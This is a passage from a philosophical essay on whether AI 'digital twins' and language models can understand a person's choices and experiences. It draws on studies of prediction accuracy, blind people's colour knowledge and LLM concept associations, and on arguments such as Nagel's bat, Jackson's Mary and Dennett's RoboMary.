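Later studies have been less encouraging. Toubia and colleagues released *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset of 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the first digital twins built from it were 71.7% accurate, or 87.7% of the participants' own consistency. Many of the same researchers then invited the participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compares each person's answers with their twin's.

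An AI "twin" predicts how a particular person would answer a question, and its accuracy score depends on how close its answer is to theirs. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that says 6 when the person says 5 is off by one step out of a possible six, so it scores 0.833. Twins given hundreds of the person's answers scored 0.748 on average, barely above the 0.746 scored by twins given only 14 demographic facts. A model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

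The full twins were better than the demographic ones at telling people apart. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which shows whether people with higher answers have twins with higher answers. It averaged 0.20 for the full twins and 0.145 for the demographic ones. This correlation can improve without any gain in accuracy. For example, if two women rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4, demographic twins might answer 3 for both. Better-informed twins might answer 3 and 5, which puts the women in the right order but is still off by one point each time.

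Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reanalysed these data and three other datasets. For each question, they predicted everyone's answer using the average of the other participants' answers. This beat the language model in all four datasets, by between 1.1 and 2.9 points out of 100. The comparison puts the model at a slight disadvantage, because it was not given anyone else's answers to the question. But it confirms that a twin can score well while capturing very little about the person it represents.

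Ahn and colleagues then asked whether the twins were missing anything predictable. People in *Twin-2K-500* had answered some questions twice, so the researchers could separate lasting differences between people from changes of mood or careless answers. About 61% of the variation around the average answers was lasting. Most of this lasting variation was specific to individual questions; for example, someone might like jazz more than most people do but coriander less. The twins recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, whereas the participants' own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%.

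Ana's refusal looks like a difference of this kind. If she is generally keen on new technology, trusts doctors and has a high tolerance for risk, a twin that relied on those general traits would predict that she would agree to the operation.

Park and colleagues' simulations look much better, possibly in part because Peng's team and Ahn's team tested older models. Park and colleagues also checked whether their simulations resembled the particular person or just a generic one, a test that Peng's twins had failed. Simulations based on both the interview and the survey agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time.

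The questions differed too, and I suspect this matters more. Park's best simulations were given other answers from the General Social Survey. Kinzinger and Hartmann also predicted survey answers from other answers in the same survey, and got a correlation of up to 0.59. In the economic games, where participants decided what to do with real money, the interviews did not help Park's simulations at all, and none of the prompted simulations came closer to people's choices than the average choice did. Ahn and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Twin-2K-500*. The twins recovered a noticeable part of the question-specific differences on questions about support for policies, and almost none on the rest.

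Fine-tuning is the remedy the P4 relies on, but the evidence for it is mixed. It raised Park's smaller model from 69.0% to 75.2%, but that model had trained on other people's answers to the questions it was tested on. Ahn and colleagues examined two fine-tuned models, and both recovered less of what was distinctive about a person than they had before fine-tuning. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* discusses the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin's related objection that producing text that resembles a patient's writing is a different task from predicting her medical choices. A P4 trained on S's emails might write a convincing message about her holidays but still be wrong about the feeding tube if the emails contained nothing relevant to that choice.

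### Two ways of arriving at the same refusal

*AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) gives a reason to think that a twin could still be missing something even if these problems were solved and it predicted every choice Ana made. Villiger draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who holds that one option can be better than, worse than, as good as, or *on a par* with another. Options on a par are comparable and matter about equally, but they are good in such different ways that neither is better.

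Parity is different from a tie. *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (Kozlovski, 2023) illustrates the difference with someone choosing between a career in music and a career in accounting, neither of which seems better. If the two were exactly equal, an extra $500 a year for the accountant would make accounting the better choice. But the raise can make the accounting job better than it was without making it better than music.

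Chang describes two ways of choosing in such a case. A person can drift, taking one option without committing to it. Or she can commit, using her will to make some feature of the option count for more. The commitment gives her a reason she did not have before.

Ana could have arrived at her refusal in two ways. In the first, she compared her present life with life after an implant and found her present life better for her. In the second, she saw strong reasons for both. The implant offered some awareness of the sounds around her and a greater sense of safety, while her present life offered ease among people who share her language. Even a shorter course of training would not have settled the choice. She then decided to be someone who lives in sign language, and that decision became a reason to refuse. In both cases she turns down the hospital's offer and will do so again next year.

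Villiger's point is that the record of what she does cannot tell us which version is true. If you commit to tennis when it is on a par with football, you will choose tennis again next time, exactly as if you had always preferred it. If you drift, you may choose football next time, and look as if you were indifferent. (A drifter who took one of the surveys above might well change her answer after two weeks, and the researchers would count this as noise.)

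The difference matters when Ana asks the system whether it understands why she refused. If the second version is true and the system answers that she has always preferred a life in sign, it has mistaken something she did for something she discovered about herself. It might then tell an equally torn friend of Ana's that refusing is right for a woman like her, and the friend would lose the chance to decide for herself what kind of life to commit to.

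If living on with a feeding tube and being allowed to die were on a par for S, and she never committed to either, there may be no preference for a P4 to discover. A prediction of 50% could mean that the system had too little information about what she wanted, or that she had no preference.

Philosophers disagree about whether parity exists. Villiger lists three rival explanations of why some choices are hard: we don't know enough about the options, "better" is too vague a word to settle the case, or the values involved can't be compared at all. The $500 argument does not rule out the first, because someone who had no idea which career would suit her better would also be unmoved by a slightly higher salary. If Ana only lacked information, there was a right answer for her all along. Either way, her record doesn't show whether she was torn, ignorant or certain.

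A language model has more than a record of choices, of course. Ana might type that she could have gone either way and then made up her mind who she wanted to be. That is good evidence of commitment, and a system that reads her messages can use it, although people do tend to forget how close a decision was. Villiger himself suggests that developers could program AI systems to flag possible cases of parity, for example where the options serve different kinds of value and the data fit several explanations of the choice equally well. (He has a separate argument about choices whose value a person can learn only by living through them.)

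### Prediction as evidence

The best reply to all this is that accurate forecasts about many different things would be strong evidence of understanding, even though a single forecast is weak evidence. The hospital's formula can't predict whether Ana would want an implant for a deaf child of her own. A system that answered many such questions correctly, including ones where Ana differs from other Deaf women of her age, could hardly be relying on a few correlations and would need to track something very like her reasons. For Dennett, this kind of predictive success is all there is to having beliefs about her.

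I think this reply is largely right about functional understanding. Villiger's argument does not defeat it, because a system that missed the difference between preferring and committing could still have much of the rest of that understanding. Ana's own mother might miss the difference. But the reply still lacks an example of a system that predicts well when the questions are new. Peng and colleagues tested the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected, which people show without needing to have read about it. Their twins showed the effect strongly in a famous version of the experiment, which was probably in the model's training data, but not in a version the researchers had just designed.

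This may be a practical limit. Ahn and colleagues fitted an ordinary statistical model to the same records the twins had used, together with other participants' answers to the question at hand. The statistical model explained about 15% of how people in *Twin-2K-500* differed from the average, compared with about 5% for the language model. So the records contained more information about each person than the twins extracted, at least for a system that could also learn from other people's answers.

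Earp and colleagues doubt that a P4 needs to understand anyone. They argue that if Grandpa would refuse treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of recovery, it helps his family to know this even if nobody can explain why he would refuse. They add that a P4 could at least offer reasons for people to check. In their example, a P4 predicts that John would not want to live on if he could no longer communicate with his family. It supports this with an email from June 1990, in which John said so after a friend's father had a stroke. The email might not be what produced the prediction, since a language model can supply a plausible reason after the fact. But John's wife could read it, and she might remember whether he still felt that way later.

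## What can be learned about experience from language alone

Developers build a digital twin from one person's words, but a language model answering Ana has mostly other people's words to draw on. So it matters how much of an experience people put into words, and how much a reader who has never had it can recover.

People who have been blind from birth are the best human test of what language alone can teach about experience, because they can learn about colour only from what others tell them. *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, by the English philosopher John Locke, tells of a studious blind man who announced that he finally understood what scarlet was, and said it was like the sound of a trumpet. *Aligning sensations* quotes the story in full. Locke thought that nobody could get closer than this through words.

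### What blind people know about colour

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults to sort cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by similar shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. For each group, the researchers calculated how often each pair of animals ended up in the same pile. The correlation between the two groups' results was 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour. Sighted participants consistently made piles of white, pink or grey animals, for example, while the blind participants' piles showed no such groups.

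Blind people did worst on animals' colour, which is the easiest feature to describe. Sighted participants explained how they had sorted animals into piles by colour in one or two words, and mostly used the same ones. Their explanations of the shape piles were long and varied a great deal, yet blind and sighted people agreed most about shape. This suggests that blind people don't learn what animals look like mainly by remembering descriptions, because they would then have done worst on whatever is hardest to describe.

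Kim and her colleagues think that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is, and their participants' answers support this. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. More than half said that sharks have scales, compared with 20% of the sighted participants. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily. Asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, most sighted participants chose the parrot and most blind participants chose the giraffe.

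This method fails for colour because polar bears, swans and sheep are all white. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, offered a different explanation, that sighted people's language is little help in learning the typical colours of animals. Kim and colleagues say their data cannot rule out Locke's own explanation, that a blind person can connect the word "round" to things they have felt but has no such experience to connect to "yellow".

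In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) tested a deeper kind of knowledge by asking blind and sighted adults how likely two things of the same kind, such as two lemons or two cars, were to have the same colour. Blind participants were less likely to know that bananas are yellow. But like sighted people, they judged that two bananas would probably match, and according to the National Eye Institute (2021) they also understood why. They even made similar judgements about invented objects, which nobody could have described to them. Barratt, who reported the study for the British Psychological Society, says the blind participants inferred the answers from the category alone.

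Blind people also pick up subtler things about color. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many of them know red is closer to orange than to green. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (2018), Barilari, de Heering and colleagues found that people who lost their sight early also think of red as heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

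However, knowing a colour is different from using it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruit and vegetables, but did not use colour when they sorted the same items into groups. Something similar is true of language models.

### Comparing a model's concepts with people's

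Researchers have three main ways to compare what a word means to a model with what it means to people. They can ask the model which things are alike, as in the card-sorting task. They can ask it for ratings, such as how strongly "flower" involves smell on a scale from 0 to 5. Or they can give it a word and ask for associations. In each case they give people the same task and calculate how well the answers match.

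In *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate 4,442 words on 18 scales for which large sets of human ratings already existed. Seven scales cover qualities such as how pleasant a word is and how easy it is to picture. The other 11 cover the senses, including sensations inside the body, and actions with different parts of the body.

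GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both came very close to people on pleasantness, with correlations above 0.9. On the seven less bodily scales, the median correlation was 0.64 for GPT-3.5 and 0.77 for GPT-4, but on the senses and actions it was only 0.35 and 0.57. The version that Xu and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 reaches the same broad conclusion, that models recover the non-bodily features of concepts much better than the bodily ones.

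People also disagree with one another about such ratings, so the researchers checked whether a model's ratings differed from an individual's more than another person's did. GPT-4's ratings were about as close to people's as people's were to each other's for sight, touch, taste and sensations inside the body, but not for hearing, smell or most kinds of movement.

OpenAI trained GPT-4 on images as well as text, and GPT-3.5 on text alone. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely related to sight. The correlation for how easy a word is to picture, for example, rose from 0.26 to 0.91. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that training on images helped with touch as well as sight. But OpenAI has published little about how else the two models differ, so the evidence is only suggestive.

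### The gap between knowing and mentioning

Rating tasks specify what a model should think about. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) examines what models think of on their own when given an abstract word such as "justice" or "adventure". It repeats two experiments, originally done with people, on 21 language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

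In the first, they gave each model 293 abstract nouns and asked for four associations, situations or properties per noun, as spontaneously as possible. The instructions gave "hug, friends, joy, sun" as an example for "sympathy". Another model then classified each answer as something the senses can take in (like "hug"), something social ("friends"), an emotion or internal state ("joy"), or a verbal association ("sun").

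Compared with people, the models gave far more verbal associations and far fewer emotions and internal states. They also differed in which words prompted which kind of answer. For each of the four categories of answer, the researchers correlated how often each noun prompted that kind of answer from people and from the model, then averaged the four correlations. The best model scored about 0.37. The human ceiling was about 0.97, an estimate of how well the averages of two separate groups of people would match.

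The second experiment used 236 abstract words and different categories. The model had to give five clues from which a partner could guess the word. The best score was 0.36 (0.33 in the main text), against a ceiling of 0.91.

In the third experiment, the models again gave ratings, this time of 751 nouns on 14 scales, by saying how far they agreed with statements such as "I relate this word with human emotion." The best model now reached 0.76. The human ceiling is about 0.89 in the paper's main text but 0.78 in an appendix. The lower figure would mean that the best models rate words about as well as anyone could.

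| | Free listing | Guessing-game clues | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ceiling | 0.974 | 0.909 | 0.89 or 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.375 | 0.232 | 0.707 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.373 | 0.317 | 0.703 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.301 | 0.281 | 0.717 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.277 | 0.169 | 0.760 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.264 | 0.241 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.256 | 0.170 | 0.719 |

Larger models tended to give better ratings, but they didn't tend to produce more human-like lists. Qwen3 8B, a small model that anyone can download, produced more human-like lists than Claude Opus 4.6. The models resembled one another much more than they resembled people, even though different companies built them.

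The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the human answers in the first experiment came from a study of German words, while the models worked with English translations. However, the second experiment avoids this problem and finds a similar gap. A model also sorted the answers, but the scores barely changed when people re-sorted some of them.

A more important reason is that the ceiling compares one group's average with another's, which smooths out individual quirks. About 30 people gave clues for each word in the second experiment. The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to relate the reliability *R* of a group of *N* people to that of one member, is

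*r* = *R* / (*N* − (*N* − 1)*R*).

With *R* = 0.909 and *N* = 30, *r* is about 0.25, which is roughly the correlation expected between two individuals' clues. The expected correlation between one individual's clues and the group's average is about 0.48. The best model therefore does worse than a typical person, even when its answers are averaged over ten attempts, but its score is much closer to a typical person's than to the ceiling of 0.91.

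Listing different features of a thing doesn't always mean understanding it less well. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* reports that blind people list fewer perceptual features of animals than sighted people do, but it would be odd to conclude from this that blind people don't understand what a horse is.

### What Ana would have to ask

Suppose Ana had asked a model what to consider before she decided. A model that relied on the words that usually accompany "cochlear implant" would list surgery, rehabilitation, cost and perhaps Deaf culture. These are all relevant, but the list might leave out how she would feel at dinner after a day of straining to make sense of noises, with her friends signing and her head aching. The same model could probably describe that dinner well if she asked about it. But people often seek advice because they don't know what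 to ask about, and a good friend would bring up the dinner without being asked.

Four words about "justice" are very different from a reply to Ana. Developers train assistants to be considerate, and many readily mention feelings when a user describes a personal problem. Chlapanis and colleagues did not test such conversations, so their findings are a reason to check what models leave out of advice, but not evidence that models leave out feelings.

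Telling the model to consider feelings would certainly make it mention more of them, but they might be the wrong ones. Chlapanis and colleagues tried something comparable inside a small model, Gemma 3 4B. They found a feature whose activity tracked people's ratings of how far words involve emotions and other internal states. When they forced it to a high value, the share of internal states in the model's lists rose by 9.4 percentage points. They point out that this does not close the gap, since it overrides how the model would otherwise determine when internal states are relevant. A model told to discuss emotions might tell Ana that she must be frightened of the operation, or sad about the music she has missed, because stories about deaf people often describe these feelings.

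A better remedy would use what models do well. Their ratings are good evidence that, when asked, they can tell which words people connect with emotion. Before replying, a system could go through the parts of Ana's life that the implant would affect and describe how each change might feel to her. Many current models already work through a problem in writing before they answer. Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether this step would make models' advice more like a good friend's.

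### Borrowed grounding or shared structure

Even if such a system did bring up the dinner unprompted, some philosophers would still say that its words about tiredness were empty. Their objection goes back to what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the *symbol grounding problem* in 1990, the question of how symbols that a system handles by rules come to be connected with the things they stand for. Someone who looks up a word in a dictionary written entirely in a language she doesn't know will find only more words she doesn't know, and she can't understand any of them until some are connected with something other than words.

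Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models get around this problem without solving it. The people who wrote that snow is white had seen and felt snow, and others could ask them to justify what they said. Their experience left patterns in their writing, and a model can use these patterns without having had the experience itself, so it depends on human writers for its grounding.

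The paper represents this with a diagram of arrows between sets. A person in some situation, a member of the set *H*, can reach claims about the world by consulting and interpreting texts. A separate arrow, *x*: *H* → *W*, represents experience and leads from the person's situation to ways the world could be. The model's route runs from a prompt through tokens and trained parameters to an output, which a human reader then interprets as a claim about the world. This route has no arrow for experience. If Ana reads a model's moving passage about exhaustion, then according to Floridi and colleagues she gives it meaning, with help from the tired people who wrote the original texts.

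Floridi and colleagues say the same of models that take in pictures, and even of robots, because a photograph or a sensor reading is only another representation. This seems to be the weakest part of their case. The eye also turns light into signals for the brain to process, so they need to explain why a person's signals amount to experience of the world and a robot's do not. If the answer is that people are conscious, then consciousness explains the difference and grounding adds little. Floridi and colleagues do acknowledge that it is contentious whether a machine with a rich enough connection to its surroundings could have grounding of its own.

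Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defend the rival view that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. On this view, understanding "red" means placing it closer to orange than to green, connecting it with blood and stop signs, and using it to draw the right conclusions. If a model learns these relations from text, it doesn't matter that only other people have seen the color. Floridi and colleagues reply that in people these relations rest on the senses and on shared practices, so a model gets only the "shadows" of meaningful language.

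The evidence from the blind participants supports part of each view. They had learned nearly everything they knew about colour from sighted people, yet they could work out whether two invented objects would match. Knowledge learned from others can therefore support real understanding, at least of the functional kind. But the participants also knew objects such as bananas from holding and eating them. Guy Dove, whom Floridi and colleagues also cite, argues that language lets people think far beyond what they have sensed, but that this ability requires a body. The evidence from blindness can't settle whether he is right, because it concerns people who lack only one sense.

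A model trained only on text is the nearest thing there is to a learner with no senses, and some of these models do surprisingly well on ratings. In *The Grounding Gap*, Qwen3 8B, which takes in no images, scored 0.81 on the scales for colour, taste, touch, shape and sound. Qwen3-VL 8B, a related model of the same nominal size that does take in images, scored 0.30. The two may differ in other ways, but the comparison weakens the suggestion that a model needs pictures to give human-like answers about the senses. The exception is movement. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 0.12 on the scale for self-motion, and larger models were no more reliable on it than smaller ones.

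So text carries much of the structure of experience. But the free lists are a problem for the view that this structure is enough for understanding, because what a word brings to mind is part of its place among other concepts, and the models get much of this wrong. Even getting all of it right would not persuade Floridi and colleagues that the models understand.

The structural view seems better at answering whether a model can explain Ana's refusal and foresee what would change her mind. The blind participants show that people can reason well about things they know only at second hand, and it is hard to see why the source of the knowledge should matter if the conclusions are right. It is harder to say whether the model knows what her tiredness is like. Philosophers often discuss this kind of question using the case of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has never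 seen it.

### Whether the gap will close

Chlapanis and colleagues doubt that more text and bigger models will close the gap. Larger models did no better at listing, and one would expect a system trained to predict words from other words to rely heavily on verbal associations. They suggest that developers may need new training methods or a different kind of model.

This is a fair inference about training models in the same way on a larger scale, but it is too early to conclude that the gap is inherent to language models. The information is largely present in both the ratings and the internal features, and the researchers did not try to train a model to use it. Developers have had little reason to care what a model associates with the word "adventure". If they rewarded models for mentioning what people would mention, the scores would probably rise. On present evidence, the failure to mention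 feelings looks like a practical limit, while the weakness on movement might be harder to fix.

Another practical limit is that sign languages have no widely used written form, so much of what Deaf people say to each other in everyday conversation never becomes text. Hearing people, however, have written about deafness for centuries. Recordings of signed conversation could help, if the people in them agreed to it.

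A perfect match with the human lists, like a high score on the emotion tests, would only show that a model knew what is typical. For the word "silence", a typical list might include "peace", "night" and "loneliness". Ana has never heard sound, and the word might make her think of a room full of hearing people moving their mouths, or of nothing in particular. The model would have to learn from Ana what the word brings to mind for her.

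## Knowing what an option would be like

Ana could tell a model what the word "silence" brings to mind for her, and the model could use this for the rest of the conversation. But many philosophers think that phenomenal knowledge, which is knowledge of what an experience is like, comes only from having the experience, so she could not convey it however well she wrote. If they are right, no amount of reading about hearing, or about life in sign language, would teach a model what either is like.

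### Nagel's bat

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel (1974), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, chose bats because almost everyone believes that they have experiences, although they perceive the world mainly by sonar, shrieking and detecting the echoes. In steps, his argument runs:

1. If a creature is conscious, there is something it is like for that creature to have its experiences.
2. To form a conception of what this is like, one has to take up the creature's point of view.
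3. People do this by imagination, which has only their own experience to work with.
4. No human sense works like a bat's sonar.
5. Therefore people can form at most a sketchy conception of what it is like to be a bat.

Nagel wants to know what it is like for a bat to be a bat. If you imagine having webbed arms and poor eyesight and spending the day upside down in an attic, you learn only what it would be like for you to behave as a bat does. We can reasonably suppose that bats feel some version of pain, fear and hunger, but we can't tell what is distinctive about a bat's versions.

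Nagel uses "point of view" to mean a type that many similar individuals share, not one person's outlook. One person can often take up another's point of view, but this gets harder the more the two differ. He says that the experience of someone deaf and blind from birth is not accessible to him, and that his is presumably not accessible to them.

Ana could still learn the science of hearing and become an expert on acoustics, which a language model can already explain to her. Nagel points out that physicists left the listener's point of view behind when they discovered that sound is a wave in air or some other medium.

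### Mary, and a machine that has read everything

The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson first told the story of Mary in 1982. She is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, learning from black-and-white books and television. She knows every physical fact about people, including what each of their internal states does. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, sets out the argument like this:

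1. Before her release, Mary knows everything physical there is to know about other people.
2. Her knowledge of other people is still incomplete at that point, since she discovers something new about them when she gets out.
3. Therefore there are truths about other people that the physical account leaves out.

He was arguing against physicalism, the view that the world is entirely physical. He added that more brainpower would not have helped Mary, since she will not say on her release that she could have worked it all out by logic. He also stressed that she lacked knowledge about other people. It is unsurprising that she learns something about her own experience of red, because she had never had one. The problem for physicalism is that everyone else's experiences had a feature that was obvious to them and hidden from her.

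A similar argument applies to a machine:

1. A model has read everything that anyone has written about hearing and deafness.
2. It does not know what it is like to hear, or to live as a deaf signer.
3. Therefore there is something about hearing people and deaf people that it does not know.

This conclusion is more modest than Jackson's, and a physicalist can accept it. The model in the first premise also has much less information than Mary. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, her story is set in a future when scientists have discovered all the physical facts, but a model has only what people have written so far.

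The difference matters because two well-known objections to Jackson don't help the case for machine understanding. Daniel Dennett complains that readers never really imagine Mary having all the physical information (quoted in Johann, 2010). They imagine that she knows "lots and lots", and it would be no surprise if someone like that learned something from seeing a tomato. A language model also has "lots and lots" of information rather than all of it.

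The other objection is Jackson's own, since he later changed his mind. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he compares colour with motion. If motion in our world is nothing more than being in different places at different times, someone who knew where everything was at every moment could deduce how things move. Jackson now thinks that one could in principle deduce the redness of our reds in a similar way, from enough information about the physical world. A model that has only read books and web pages does not have that information.

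### An ability instead of a fact

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow accept that something important happens to Mary when she sees red, but they deny that she learns a fact. As Jackson summarises their view, she gains an ability to imagine or represent the experience. She already knew all the facts, much as someone might know everything about whistling and still be unable to whistle.

Jackson replies by supposing that Mary heard a lecture on scepticism about other minds while she was still in her room. After her release she looks at a tomato and thinks that she now knows more about other people's experiences. Then she remembers the lecture and wonders whether she is generalising wildly from one case. Her abilities stay the same while she worries, so she must instead be worrying about whether she has learned a fact about other people. Jackson admits that this is not a proof. A defender of Lewis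 and Nemirow could say that Mary is wondering whether her new ability works for other people. But whether it works depends on what their experiences are like, which again looks like a matter of fact.

If Lewis and Nemirow are right, a model could know every fact about Ana and lack only the ability to imagine her evening at a table of people talking. Whether it could acquire this ability depends on what imagining is. A model that takes in sound can identify a trumpet in a recording, and most models can describe a dinner party in detail and work out who would get tired first. If imagining means using an internal representation of a scene for tasks like these, a machine could do it. If it means calling up something like the experience itself, an unconscious machine could not.

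### An old fact under a new concept

Many physicalists give a different answer, which Ball (2009) explains and then attacks in *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts*. They say that when Mary leaves her room, she starts to think in a new way about a fact she already knew, that ripe tomatoes cause experiences of red. She can do so because she has acquired a *phenomenal concept*, one that people can normally have only after the experience it concerns. Similarly, someone could believe that Mark Twain is a writer but doubt that Samuel Clemens is. These are different beliefs, but the same fact makes both true, because Twain was Clemens.

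On this view, a machine could know every fact about how tired lip-reading makes Ana and lack only a way of thinking about that tiredness. This lack can still make a practical difference. A hotel clerk told to look after Samuel Clemens might leave Mark Twain waiting in the lobby because he doesn't know they are the same man. A doctor may know from research that lip-reading is tiring but never connect this with how he felt after his last night shift.

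Perhaps a machine could acquire the missing concept. A reader's comment on *mAIry's room*, a LessWrong post about an AI version of Mary, suggests that such an AI could store a memory of red and then claim that red looks like that memory, which it could not have formulated before. The claim has content because it could be false, as it would be if someone showed the AI a green apple and said that humans call this colour "red". Whether the stored memory would feel like anything to the AI is a separate question.

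Having the experience may not be enough either. Ball discusses a variation by the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin, in which a scientist called Marianna leaves her colourless room for another that contains only random, unlabelled splashes of paint. Unlike Mary, she can look at one of them and ask whether this is what it's like to see red, but she may be unable to answer.

Ana could be in much the same position on the day a clinic switched on her implant. She would have new sensations without knowing which sound was a door and which was a voice. Trying out the sounds would teach her something about hearing, but not what hearing is like for somebody who has used an implant for years.

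### Borrowing the concept

Papineau explains that older physicalists thought all our concepts of conscious states were functional, so Mary would have had them in her room. Ball also thinks she had the concept all along, but for a different reason. He distinguishes a concept from a *conception*, which is the set of beliefs someone associates with the concept. Putnam had the concept of an elm even though his conception of elms didn't include enough for him to tell one from a beech.

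The philosopher Tyler Burge described a man who believes he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so the man is wrong, but his belief is still about arthritis. When his doctor corrects him, he accepts he was mistaken and doesn't insist that he meant something else by the word. In Ball's view, the man has the concept because he belongs to a community of people who use the word and lets their usage determine what it applies to.

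The same goes for Mary, who has read and listened to people who have seen red. After her release, Ball argues, she can truthfully say "I used to wonder what it's like to see red, but now I know". She now knows the same thing she used to wonder about, so she must have been able to think about it before. His argument also covers a Mary who had grown up alone and discovered all the science herself, because she could pick out a brain state she had never been in and introduce a word for what it is like to be in it.

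David Hume wrote that a deaf man cannot form any notion of sounds. If Ball is right, Hume was wrong, and Ana can wonder what hearing is like as well as anyone. A language model could perhaps acquire the concept in the same way, if it has thoughts at all. It learned its words from people who use them to talk about their experiences. Like the man with the sore thigh, it also accepts correction, though sometimes too readily.

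Ball grants, however, that Mary's conception of red is impoverished while she is in her room, because it includes no images or memories of red. He leaves the question of what she gains when she gets out to another paper. Alter, in *Social Externalism and the Knowledge Argument*, replies that Jackson's argument can survive with modest changes even if Mary borrows the concept from her community. He appeals to mastery of a concept rather than mere possession. Ball, in *Consciousness and Conceptual Mastery*, answers that no such appeal is likely to work. Whichever of them is right, a model could think and talk about Ana's tiredness and still lack whatever Mary lacked.

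### A robot that gives itself the answer

Dennett thinks that a Mary who really knew all the physical facts would learn nothing from seeing the tomato. In "What RoboMary Knows", a chapter of *Sweet Dreams* (2005), he retells the story with a robot so that readers can follow each step. He had already argued in *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds* (1994) that robots could in principle be conscious. The best reason to think so, he wrote, is that human beings are conscious and are themselves a sort of robot.

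RoboMary has black-and-white cameras, but the rest of her hardware is standard for a robot that sees in colour. While she waits for colour cameras, she studies how other robots of her model encode colours. Then she writes software that adds the right codes to her camera images, so that a banana that looks grey gets the code for yellow. She checks her internal numbers against those of colour-sighted robots looking at the same things. Nothing surprises her when the colour cameras arrive.

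The obvious objection is that RoboMary gave herself the experience of yellow, when she was supposed to work out what it was like from the facts. Jackson never denied that Mary would know what red is like if she found a way to make herself see it.

Dennett therefore adds a second robot, Locked RoboMary, who cannot put colour codes into her own visual system. She builds a detailed model of herself without the lock and works out what state it would be in after seeing a ripe tomato in colour. This state includes all the resulting dispositions, such as what she would compare the colour with and how she would react to seeing it again. She then puts herself into that state by means the lock does not block. Dennett concludes that she knows what it is like to see red, because she is now just like a robot that has recently seen it, even though she has never had a colour code in her visual system.

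Suppose, however, that Locked RoboMary calculates a complete description of the state but does not enter it. She is then roughly where Mary was. Either she already knows what red is like and has no need to enter the state, or the description was not enough. Dennett can reply that he promised no more than the aim Michael Beaton attributes to him in *What RoboDennett still doesn't know* (2005), which is to show that Mary will be *able to come to know* what seeing in colour is like if she fully understands the physical facts. RoboMary knows from her understanding exactly how to change herself, and a human Mary might fail only because people cannot rewire their own brains at will.

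That is a fair reply, but it brings Dennett close to Lewis and Nemirow, since what the robot finally gains looks much like an ability. It also doesn't refute those who believe in phenomenal concepts. RoboMary in effect performs neurosurgery on herself, and, as Ball notes, Michael Tye allowed in 2000, when he still defended such concepts, that people might acquire them that way instead of through the usual experience.

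A deeper doubt is whether being in the right state amounts to knowing what red is like. Beaton thinks that Dennett's reasoning is flawed and that the flaw is central to functionalism. The reasoning depends on Dennett's claim that there is "no fact of the matter" about what subjective experience consists in. If he is right, a robot with all the dispositions of one that has seen red has nothing left to learn, but if there is a further fact, Locked RoboMary may have acquired only the disposition to say that she knows what red is like. The story illustrates functionalism vividly, but someone who doubts functionalism has no reason to accept the ending.

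Even if Dennett is right about RoboMary, a language model cannot use her method with Ana. RoboMary has the same design as the robots she studies, can read their internal states and can rewrite her own. The model has only what Ana types, works very differently from her brain, and cannot ordinarily change its own parameters during the conversation. Researchers could find a feature in the model that tracks talk of exhaustion and set it high, as they did with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The model would probably then write like someone exhausted, but this would not be evidence that it was in a state like Ana's.

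RoboMary suggests that one machine might know another of the same design better than any person can know another person, if such machines experience anything. To know Ana in this way, a machine would probably need to run a simulation of a brain very like hers. It would then be unclear whether the machine had learned what her life is like or merely contained somebody who knew. The same question arose about the man in Searle's room who runs a simulation of a bilingual person.

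### Two claims about machines

People who use Mary against AI often run together two claims:

- A system without consciousness has no phenomenal knowledge at all.
- Anyone who has not had a particular experience lacks that piece of phenomenal knowledge.

Mary's story supports only the claim about particular experiences, because she is conscious throughout and already knows what grey looks like. Ana's hearing doctor is in the same position when it comes to a life in sign. Any outsider has this limit, so it would be unfair to hold it against machines alone. The claim about consciousness, if true, describes a limit of a kind of system, and a machine that became conscious would no longer have it.

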